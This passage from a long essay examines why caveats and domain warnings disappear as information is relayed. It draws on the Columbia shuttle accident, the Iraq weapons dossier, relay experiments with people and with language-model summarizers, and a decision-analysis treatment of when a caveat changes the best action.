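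Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, followed information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, through 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain read six media articles on triclosan's benefits and suspected harms, for three minutes each, and then discussed the subject with the second person in an open conversation with no time limit. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. Everyone received a flat 15 euros. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 units of information.

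Most of the units disappeared. In one chain described in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30, the second passed on 13 of them, and three reached the end, all distorted. People also introduced seven new ones, of which two survived. Across all the chains, the chance that a given unit would vanish was high in the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2 per handoff. That happens to match the 0.8 chance of survival in the arithmetic, but only for the later handoffs. If a caveat had the same chance of surviving the first handoff as a unit in that chain, and a 0.8 chance at each of the next three, its chance of arriving would be 22% instead of 41%.

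The researchers sorted the information into side effects, personal anecdotes, where triclosan is found, and everything else, and found no significant difference in how well each category survived. They had no category for caveats, so the experiment can't show whether caveats are more likely to be lost than other details.

The experiment does show that relays can favour one side, since alarming statements outlasted reassuring ones. In the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remain by the tenth position in the chain. The opposite happened at NASA, where the reassurance was passed on and the alarm was lost. The experiment suggests that this difference arose because people tilt a message towards what they already believe. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to filter out the reassuring statements, and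 those who thought it less dangerous tended to filter out the alarming ones, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In the researchers' simulations, the effect was stronger in chains of like-minded people. People who relay a message in good faith may therefore lose a warning or amplify it, depending on what they expect, and people at NASA had come to expect that foam was a maintenance matter.

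Shortening may also cause loss, since even a summary written by one person has to leave something out. To separate this from repeated retelling, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, hired crowd workers to shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one condition, each worker shortened the previous worker's summary, from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then 500, 250, 125 and 64. In the other, each worker shortened the original abstract directly to one of those lengths. Each abstract had eight summaries per length in each condition. Judges then rated whether the summaries captured, partly captured, omitted or contradicted the main facts.

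The relayed summaries stated the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed once the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors. The workers' summaries gradually lost this qualification, and the last one in the chain that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reprint contradicts the abstract, because the study's conclusion depended on the qualification.

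Relayed summaries kept a smaller share of conclusions and a larger share of supporting detail than direct ones, which is closer to the reverse of what uncertainty absorption would predict. At 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% of the facts that remained fully intact in relayed summaries, compared with 13% in direct ones. Facts about the participants, such as their age and sex, made up 29%, compared with 14%. A domain warning depends on these facts because they define the people to whom a medical result applies. But a reader who learns that a study covered people aged 50 to 71 without learning what it found has no use for the limit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not code caveats as a category either.

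They also found that workers who knew more about the subject lost fewer facts when they summarized the original, but the difference was not statistically significant when they summarized somebody else's summary. So an expert manager in the middle of a hierarchy may not be able to recover facts that the person below left out. For most kinds of fact, though not for conclusions, workers who started from the best summary of the previous round did about as well as those who had the original, or better.

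### Relays of machines

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of the summaries that pass between people. Researchers have examined what happens to caveats in these summaries more directly than they did in the human experiments. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the original by dropping a quantity or qualifier, restating a past result as a general truth in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

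According to one original text, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose and the duration, so a single step removed the result's domain of validity, meaning the conditions under which it held.

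Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, and neither did the summaries of medical articles that experts wrote for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. By this measure, a competent summarizer can pass on findings without any loss to the reader, even though the measure is somewhat strict and counts a mere change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader claim.

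Peters and Chin-Yee also noticed that the overgeneralized summaries often contained words like "suggests" and "may", which made them sound cautious even though they left out the limits. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of Japanese YouTube videos. When a model compressed the transcripts, it tended to drop conversational hedges (expressions of hesitation in ordinary speech) but largely kept formal ones. The strength of the effect depended on how the researchers set up the input. Engineers usually use conversational language to voice doubts in meetings, so an automatic summary could leave out the doubts and keep the formal phrases.

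Medical notes allow a more exact test because doctors attach a degree of certainty to each diagnosis. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 such statements, rated on a five-level scale of certainty. They had three models summarize the documents for another clinician or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and made about two in five statements definite, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this.

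Some of these statements are very close to domain warnings. In one radiology note that Du and colleagues quote, the doctor could not exclude a clot in the lung because poor timing of the contrast dye limited the scan. A summary that reports no clot presents an inconclusive scan as a conclusive one. Reviewers judged only 82% of a sample of the benchmark's labels correct, but errors of that size are unlikely to account for the whole result.

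None of these experiments repeats the handoff, but Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) do in *Lost Before Translation*. They passed an invented 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous output and an instruction to share the important parts. They ran this chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) reached the end. Details such as names persisted, but evidence and qualifications decayed quickly. Asking the model to write the last version for a human reader did not restore any lost details.

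With the constant 0.8 per step in the arithmetic, the chance of surviving 100 steps would be less than one in a billion. Instead, most of the loss in the chains happened within the first 20 steps, and they hardly changed after that. Ghafouri and Ferrara followed only two hedges, so the evidence for their result on caveats is thin, and an instruction to share the important parts encourages cutting. In a separate experiment, texts that began with different degrees of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. A decision-maker at the end of such a chain would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

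Peters and Chin-Yee, and separately Du and colleagues, tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may behave differently, though not necessarily better, since most of the newer models in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample overgeneralized more than the older ones.

### From the laboratory to the organization

The experiments show that caveats can disappear when nobody wants them to, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens inside an organization. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a line of laypeople may not resemble how information really spreads, and that other kinds of information may behave differently. A crowd worker cannot call the author of the abstract, and a model in a chain receives only the last message. A manager can call the analyst or ask for the report, and has often known both the subject and the analyst for years. These differences should make relays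 inside organizations more faithful than those in the experiments.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. The participants in the triclosan chains could talk about a single subject for as long as they liked. A manager deals with dozens of subjects in meetings with a fixed agenda, and may outrank the person who would have to interrupt with a correction. Nobody has measured which of these effects are larger. To do that, researchers would have to follow many caveats through real organizations with different numbers of management layers, record where each one disappeared, and compare how often caveats and other details survived.

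The cases cannot replace such a study, because investigators look at hierarchies that failed. On Discovery's flight in 2005, the warning about extrapolation beyond Mach 18 got through much the same layers of management that had lost the warning about Crater.

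## The explanation from unwelcome news

The difference between the two flights may come from what the managers wanted to hear. On this view, people drop a caveat because it would annoy a superior, delay the schedule or earn them a reputation as troublemakers. This can happen even if the superior never punishes anyone, because subordinates who expect a bad reaction may keep quiet and never find out whether they were right.

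### Three requests for pictures

The Debris Assessment Team could not say how badly the foam had damaged Columbia without knowing where it had hit. The Defense Department could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three attempts to get the department's help.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the group that examined the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle program manager at Kennedy Space Center |
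| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance, NASA's main shuttle contractor, for employees on the Debris Assessment Team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair from NASA | Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate |

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, and she tried to find out who wanted the pictures. Four colleagues told her they knew of no "requirement" for them, and NASA withdrew its inquiry within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, whose engineers were analyzing the strike.

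The Board's chapter on these decisions, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, gives several reasons why managers did not want the pictures. Ham worried that turning the shuttle towards a camera would interrupt the science experiments. According to one person's notes, she also said they couldn't do anything about the damage even if they saw it. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp they could be.

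Bad news could also have delayed the next flight, which was about a month away and which Ham was due to help manage. NASA's rules would have required a delay if the reasoning that let it keep flying after the October foam strike was wrong. On 21 January, hours before the Debris Assessment Team's first formal meeting, Ham told the Mission Management Team that the foam was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was not much they could do about it. When a chair gives an answer before the analysts have met, it is harder for anyone to offer a different one. Yet she was not protecting the reasoning about the October strike, which she called "lousy" that same day.

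### A need that only pictures could prove

A United Space Alliance manager told Pam Madera, the Debris Assessment Team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if the team had a "mandatory need" for them. When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but they could not cite a requirement. They needed the pictures to show that the damage might be bad enough to justify taking them. The Board concluded that these engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when engineers normally have to prove that a situation is safe.

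This reversal especially weakens domain warnings, because an analyst who says that nobody has tested the formula on debris of this size is reporting a lack of evidence. That lack of evidence stops managers who need proof of safety to go ahead, but not managers who need proof of danger to stop. A domain warning can therefore reach a manager word for word and still not change the decision.

Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, recalls meeting two attitudes everywhere: "Prove it's unsafe first!" and the belief that any damage serious enough to matter would be beyond repair anyway. Together they let people dismiss any warning, either as unproven or as being about damage that can't be repaired.

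On 23 January the team discussed adding a slide about the pictures to the next morning's briefing and decided against it. Four days later a Johnson manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that the foam posed no safety-of-flight issue. They all said yes. The question did not cover the request for pictures. The Board adds that they knew most of Johnson's structural engineers still wanted pictures and had given up trying to make the request sound mandatory.

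### Rocha's e-mails

Rocha's request of 21 January contained a domain warning. He wrote that without clearer photographs there would always be big uncertainties in the "applicability/extrapolation" of old test data, and that the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". He sent it to his own engineering managers instead of through the Mission Evaluation Room. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this routing was partly why shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

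After the refusal, Rocha drafted a much blunter message. *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (Rocha, 2003) calls the refusal the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" answer and reminds readers of NASA's posters saying "if it's not safe, say so". Spaceflight Now reported that the draft listed 14 recipients, but Rocha never sent it. According to a handwritten note on the draft, he discussed it with a colleague and with his division's management. In the copy with the note, he concedes that the team might not reach a confident answer "even with" more pictures. The version the Board published removes this concession by printing "without" instead.

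Rocha told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. In 2011 he said the causes of the breakdown included an instruction not to e-mail managers in high positions, "shouting and angry talk", and a belief among colleagues that he overstated problems. Other team members told the Board that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they spoke up.

Fear explains only part of what Rocha did. On 23 January a Mission Control representative offered to try to get the pictures for him, and he declined because he thought the managers would not change their minds without definitive data. On 26 January he spoke to two Boeing analysts who were confident in their work, and he became more comfortable with the assessment. He also admits that the team's final briefing did not clearly emphasize how uncertain the modelled damage was. Engineers can hold back a warning because they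 think it is futile or have come to doubt it, as well as because they are afraid.

### The managers' account

Three managers gave their accounts at a press briefing on 22 July 2003, a month before the Board published its report. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference* (2003), Ham says that nobody raised a request for pictures at the Mission Management Team's meetings, so the team never declined one. She says she had heard by phone of a possible request and wanted to bring the right people together, but could not find out who was asking. Weeks after the accident, she learned that the people asking had attended the same meetings and had not mentioned it. She says that her remark on 21 January was thinking aloud, partly about the shuttle having no kit for repairing its heat shield.

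Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, wrote that Ham did not know about the three requests for pictures. That goes too far, since she knew somebody wanted them. Ham said she had spent much of the day looking for the source of the requests, but NASA had already called off the Defense Department at 8:30 that morning. The Board thought managers failed to hear the engineers' concerns partly because they did not ask.

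Phil Engelauf, who represented Mission Control on the management team, said in SpaceRef's transcript that the team heard the results of the Crater analysis without the details, probably because the results were good. Had they been bad, he said, "we would have talked about the underlying assumptions". If Engelauf was right, managers examined assumptions only when they disliked the answer. The warning about Crater's domain was a reason to doubt a welcome answer, so it would not have come up even if everyone had felt free to speak.

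The managers insisted that their doors were always open. A reporter said that Rocha had feared for his job and asked how they would know if others felt the same. According to SpaceRef, Engelauf replied that he had asked about a group of engineers who exchanged worried e-mails during the flight. He had spoken to the engineers' managers because engineers who felt threatened would not tell him so. Those managers satisfied him that nobody had been afraid to come forward, but engineers who were afraid would probably have hidden it from them too.

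Both sides were speaking after seven people had died, when engineers had reason to remember being afraid to speak up and managers had reason to remember being open to concerns. The messages written during the flight are better evidence, and they support the engineers' claim to have been more worried than the official briefing showed.

### Research on passing bad news upward

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). In their experiment, participants learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should call home for either good or bad news. They were more likely to tell him what kind of news it was when it was good, even though they had not caused the news and he had no power over them.

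In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give someone the result of an intelligence test. Participants took longer to report a failure than a success, but only when they believed the other person could see them. This suggests that people delivering bad news worry more about how they look than about the news itself.

In organizations, rank also affects whether people pass on bad news. *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), by Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts, reports three laboratory experiments in which participants played members of a hierarchy and chose what to pass on. They favoured good news when reporting to superiors, and withheld more when they distrusted the recipient. O'Reilly's *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978) found that low trust made people especially likely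 to withhold information that reflected badly on them. A warning that a case falls outside a model's domain often reflects badly on the analyst, because she has to admit that her own tool doesn't cover it.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion but is weaker. For *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read studied 52 pairs of managers and their bosses at three companies. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less he and his boss agreed about which of the manager's problems were hardest, particularly if he did not trust his boss. Read took disagreement as a sign of withheld information, though the two might also have judged the problems differently. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, of whom 85% recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise. The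 most common reason for staying silent was fear of being labeled negatively, much as on the Debris Assessment Team.

### The demand for a single number

The economist Charles Manski describes how an audience's demand for one number can remove caveats even from good news. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he argues that analysts meet this demand with exact predictions that rest on assumptions they can't defend. He repeats a story about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson is supposed to have replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

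Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In March 2010 it predicted that the health-care reform then before Congress would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, though the figure depended on how millions of people and companies would respond to the law. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, told Manski he expected Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges.

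Holtz-Eakin was predicting how Congress would respond, not reporting what had happened when the office tried ranges. The Bank of England is a counterexample, since it has published its inflation forecasts since 1996 as a fan of possible paths that widens with time. However, the Bank chooses its own format, while the Budget Office works for the politicians who read its estimates.

### The Iraq dossier

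The best example for comparing texts comes from British intelligence. In 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, produced several secret papers on Iraq's weapons. It also took responsibility for a dossier that the government published on 24 September to make its case to the public. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) set extracts from the secret papers and the dossier side by side.

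| Subject | Secret assessments | Published dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence | March: "sporadic and patchy". September: "limited", with much resting on judgement | No comparable warning. In his foreword, Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons |
| Chemical and biological work | August: the committee knew "little" about work since late 1998 | Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents |
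| Speed of use | Munitions "could be" with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes | Some weapons were deployable within 45 minutes of an order |

Butler's committee found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. It called the missing warnings a serious weakness, because readers may have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. It also thought the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what kind of weapon it was believed to refer to.

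The review points to the dossier's purpose as the reason for the omissions. The government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy, and this strained the committee's usual neutrality. Lack of space cannot explain the omissions, because the dossier ran to about 50 pages, far more than a typical assessment. Nor would a sentence calling the intelligence limited have revealed a secret source. The review found no sign that officials had distorted the secret assessments to suit policy.

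Evidence to Lord Hutton's separate inquiry shows how one qualification was removed. A draft said that Saddam Hussein was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, objected by e-mail that the condition supported the argument that an attack would create the threat. John Scarlett, the committee's chairman, took it out, and told the inquiry that he had based the change on his own reading of the intelligence.

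Blair had received the secret assessments with their warnings, so this was not a case of frightened subordinates hiding doubts from their leaders. The caveats disappeared between the leaders and the public, and the people who found them inconvenient already had them. Some specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff did object in writing to the dossier's certainty. Their superiors overruled them based on a report that the specialists were not allowed to see, and the Secret Intelligence Service later withdrew that report.

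### Do audiences punish uncertainty?

Analysts who hide their doubts usually assume that the audience would trust them less if they admitted those doubts. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), with 11 studies and 4,806 participants. Participants predicted uncertain events, such as the results of sports games, after reading someone's advice, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

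*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on topics such as migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range.

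False certainty can also do more harm later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement that described how well Covid-19 vaccines worked in either certain or uncertain terms. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version.

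These results are less reassuring for domain warnings than for error bars. An analyst who has left her model's domain often can't give an honest range. *Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing her situation. Americans who read a sea-level forecast with a best and worst case trusted the scientists more than those who read a single figure, but the gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

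The experiments on uncertainty also don't cover warnings that are unwelcome because of what they imply. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, found in 11 experiments that people dislike those who bring bad news, even when the news came from a random draw that the messenger did not control. The warning about Crater was uncertain and also implied that the crew might be in danger. An audience may forgive a warning for being uncertain but still resent what it implies.

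Most of these participants were members of the public with little at stake. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested officials and other development practitioners for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), and found that they responded more to good news than to bad and gave too little weight to the width of confidence intervals. Officials like these may fail to use a caveat even if they don't punish the analyst for including it.

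So analysts who leave out a range to protect their credibility probably gain little by it. The case is less clear for domain warnings, but Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest a way to word them. "Nobody has tested this formula on anything bigger than 3 cubic inches" is a confident statement about the tests, and it is more informative than "We're not sure about this result", which sounds incompetent.

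### Telling fear from compression

A missing caveat looks the same whether the writer was afraid to include it or was short of space, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about where else it should appear.

| Comparison | If people are only shortening | If people fear the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome and unwelcome details | Both disappear about equally often | Unwelcome ones disappear more often |
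| Short and long documents | More space saves the caveat | More space makes little difference |
| Private messages and official reports of similar length | Both contain it equally often | It is clearer in private |

The Columbia accident gives some evidence that fear, or at least deference, weakens warnings. Rocha's draft was blunter than anything in the official briefing. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at NASA's Langley centre, ran simulations of a landing with two flat tires, which the foam strike might have caused. According to the Board, he sent his favourable results to a wide audience at Johnson, including members of the Debris Assessment Team, but sent the most unfavourable ones only to his own managers and selected engineers. He was reporting on the same simulations in the same week, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the difference.

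Fear of giving bad news probably doesn't explain the handoff on 24 January. The Mission Evaluation Room manager told the deciding managers that there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the foam, where it hit and at what angle. He left out only that Crater was far outside its tested range. Someone afraid to mention doubt is unlikely to have volunteered those uncertainties. He more likely missed the importance of the warning about Crater's range, or thought it was a minor detail because the answer was reassuring.

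An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would give engineers the Crater analysis and ask each to summarize it for a manager. They would vary the length of the summary, whether the manager has said which answer he hopes for, and whether the engineers sign their names. If the warning disappears from short summaries whatever the manager hopes for, the cause is compression. If it disappears mainly when he hopes for good news and comes back when the summaries are anonymous, the cause is fear. If it stays missing from the anonymous summaries when he hopes for good news, the engineers have come to share his view, and encouraging them to speak up would not bring the warning back.

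## The case that many caveats should be left out

Some caveats go missing because a competent person decided, perhaps rightly, that the reader didn't need them. Explaining missing caveats only by compression or fear makes these decisions look like failures.

On 21 January 2003, the Mission Management Team discussed several other problems before it reached the foam strike. Columbia was 150 pounds too heavy for landing, a water separator was leaking, a camera had jammed and a communications link was giving trouble. Specialists were handling each problem and could no doubt have listed their assumptions, but the managers had no time for every list. People who deal with such uncertainties and pass on only their conclusions are doing their job. Pointless caveats also do harm, because they take up attention and readers who see enough of them may start to skip them all.

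### A test for caveats

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed in *Information Value Theory* (1966) how to calculate the value of information. It is how well the decision-maker can expect to do with the information, minus how well she can expect to do without it. By this measure, even a true caveat has no value for a decision unless hearing it could change the best action.

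Take some invented numbers. A vehicle may have fatal damage. A check, which always finds the damage, costs 5. Losing the vehicle and its crew costs 1,000, and a rescue works 30% of the time once people know about the damage. The check is then worth

chance of fatal damage × 0.3 × 1,000

and the decision-maker should do it if the result is more than 5.

| What she has heard | Chance of fatal damage | Chance that rescue works | Worth of the check | Best action |
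|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 0.1% | 30% | 0.3 | Skip it |
| A minor caveat | 1% | 30% | 3 | Skip it |
| A domain warning | 5% | 30% | 15 | Do it |
| The same domain warning | 5% | 0% | 0 | Skip it |

The domain warning in the third row is worth 10 to her because it leads her to run a check that costs 5 and is worth 15, which she would otherwise have skipped. The minor caveat raises her estimate of the chance of disaster tenfold, but it is worth nothing because she skips the check with or without it. She runs the check only when that chance is above about 1.7%.

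The test can mislead a summarizer who applies it to one caveat at a time. Suppose two unrelated caveats each add 0.9 percentage points to the chance of fatal damage. Either one alone raises the chance to 1%, so the summarizer drops both. Together they raise it to 1.9%, and the check is worth 5.7. If the caveats come from different teams, neither team's summarizer can see the problem.

### Warnings that readers learn to skip

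Stock caveats do damage because they lead readers to ignore genuine ones. Keeping the same numbers, suppose the chance of fatal damage is 5% when a result rests on extrapolation and 0.1% otherwise, and that cautious analysts put the same warning on both kinds of result. If one warning in ten is genuine, a reader who sees a warning should put the chance at about 0.6%, which makes the check worth 1.8. She is right to ignore every warning, including the genuine ones. In this example, warnings are worth heeding only if at least about a third of them are genuine.

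The best evidence that this happens comes from prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts, though many of those overrides may have been sensible. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied primary care in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017) and found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit rose, and fewer still when more of them were repeats. However, clinicians did not respond less and less to a newly introduced alert over time, so the problem seems to be uninformative alerts more than weariness with alerts in general.

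Evidence from weather warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more past false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether coastal residents left before a hurricane. Neither study examined caveats on an analysis, which a reader can skip without having to dismiss them.

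The Columbia Accident Investigation Board writes that NASA managers had "gradually become inured" to foam loss. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which pictures could show whether it had. But the managers had grown used to an event rather than a warning. The readiness review after the October 2002 strike is a closer example. Officials sharply criticized the fuel-tank team for writing that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue, and insisted on calling it an "accepted risk" to show that the threat was not zero. The correction was accurate, but NASA launched just as it would have with the old wording.

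According to the Board, engineers had never before used the Crater formula while a shuttle was in orbit. The warning that the debris was 640 times larger than anything in the tests was therefore new, and managers could not have grown tired of it as they might of a stock caveat.

### "Not much we can do about it"

When Linda Ham told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about the foam, she was in effect putting the chance of rescue at zero, as in the last row of the table. In that case, neither the check nor any warning about the damage has value for the crew in orbit, whether the chance of fatal damage is 5% or 50%. Her reasoning was valid, but the belief about rescue should have been examined first, because the relevance of all the engineers' doubts depended on it.

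Others shared that belief. Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert whom managers consulted, told Rodney Rocha on 23 January that nothing could be done about severe tile damage. After the accident, several NASA officials told the Board that they could not have saved the crew even if they had known about the damage.

During the flight, moments before Ham's remark, Don McCormack, the Mission Evaluation Room manager, had told her that engineers were discussing what they could do if there was damage. Rocha's e-mail that afternoon mentioned a few ideas, such as adjusting the temperature of the shuttle's structure before re-entry and limiting its turns. Two days later, the Debris Assessment Team reported that no other re-entry path would much reduce the heating around the strike. But nobody worked out a rescue because, *Today* reported, nobody had recognized the need for one. The managers had no reason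 to study a rescue because they thought the damage was minor, and no reason to look for damage because they doubted a rescue would work.

### Repair and rescue

Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, criticized NASA at a Senate hearing for not searching for options. The Washington Times (2003) quotes him as finding it "inconceivable" that a search would have come up with nothing. The Board told NASA to do the search after the fact, on the assumption that managers had learned of the damage early and had decided quickly, without regard to risk.

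NASA's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) found that Columbia's crew could have stayed in orbit until the morning of 15 February, the thirtieth day of the flight, when they would have run out of the chemical that removes carbon dioxide. If pictures taken from the ground were unclear, one astronaut could have stretched out as a bridge between the cargo bay door and the wing while another climbed down to look. NASA rated this inspection low in risk and likely to succeed. After the inspection, two plans were possible.

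- **Repair.** Astronauts would have stuffed metal tools and scraps into the hole in the wing, followed by bags of water that would freeze, with insulation on top. The aim was to delay the burning long enough for the crew to bail out at 34,000 feet. NASA's heat calculations were inconclusive, and the work could have made the hole bigger. NASA thought the chance of success low, and the Board's finding repeats its rating of "high risk".
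- **Rescue.** The shuttle Atlantis was due to launch on 1 March. With crews working around the clock, it could have been ready by 10 February. Four astronauts would have flown it to within tens of feet of Columbia and moved the seven crew members across in spacewalks, a few at a time. The Board called this "challenging but feasible".

NASA called its schedule for rescuing Columbia's crew a best case with very little margin. The pilots would have trained for two weeks instead of about a year. Atlantis would also have flown with the same type of foam that had just damaged Columbia, putting a second crew at risk.

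Spaceflight Now concluded that neither plan had any real chance, because managers never had proof of a hole and would not have launched another shuttle without understanding the foam. The second reason is serious, but the first is partly circular, since managers lacked proof because they had turned down the pictures. PBS's *Space Shuttle Rescue Scenarios* calls the crew's chance slim, which seems fair, but even a slim chance can justify a check. If the chance of fatal damage is 5%, the check in the example is worth doing once the chance of rescue passes 10%. If the loss were ten times greater, a 1% chance of rescue would be enough. The actual cost of the pictures is unknown, and the Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had asked about their cost or quality.

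Even if the warning had reached managers intact, it would probably have come too late for a rescue and left them only the repair. The Board considered a rescue conceivable if managers had been certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, but the engineers briefed the Crater analysis on the ninth day, 24 January. In NASA's timeline, word of the strike on the second day leads to an inspection on the fifth and the launch of Atlantis on 10 February. If the same process had started a week later, Atlantis would have been ready on 17 February, two days after the crew's air would have run out.

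The warning would have been far more useful on the weekend of 18 January, when a Boeing engineer first used Crater to analyse the foam strike. He had used the program only twice before and, according to the Board, already had reservations about using it for this analysis.

### Lost on the way or discounted at the start

A second defence of the managers is that nothing was lost on the way from the engineers to them. Crater had predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers judged this too pessimistic, and on 24 January they reported that their analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. McCormack passed on their conclusion, as a summarizer should.

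The engineers did discount the prediction, for two reasons. Crater had overpredicted in tests, all with small projectiles, and its formula ignores a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason is the sounder kind of argument for calling a model conservative, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a piece of foam this big.

The team also discounted a warning about the wing's leading edge, which is made of carbon panels instead of tiles. A similar formula, calibrated with ice, predicted that debris would go through the panels at angles above 15 degrees, and the team's one scenario for a strike there had an angle of 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice, and although some of them were uneasy, they did no further analysis. The foam had in fact hit the leading edge. The briefings did not cover damage there,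 and managers didn't ask about it. In later tests, foam made a hole of 16 by 17 inches in such a panel. Most of the warning about the part of the wing that failed was therefore lost within the team.

The warning about Crater's range should have reached the managers. The engineers stressed to McCormack that the debris was far larger than anything in the database. They discounted Crater's prediction but still doubted the model, and they concluded, in the Board's words, only that their analysis "did not show that a safety-of-flight issue existed". McCormack was nearly as careful when he told the managers that the analysis "does not indicate" a potential for burn-through. Ham replied, "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage", and he agreed. They had treated a failure to find danger as a finding that there was none. Hearing about the 640-fold gap in size would have made that step much harder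 to take.

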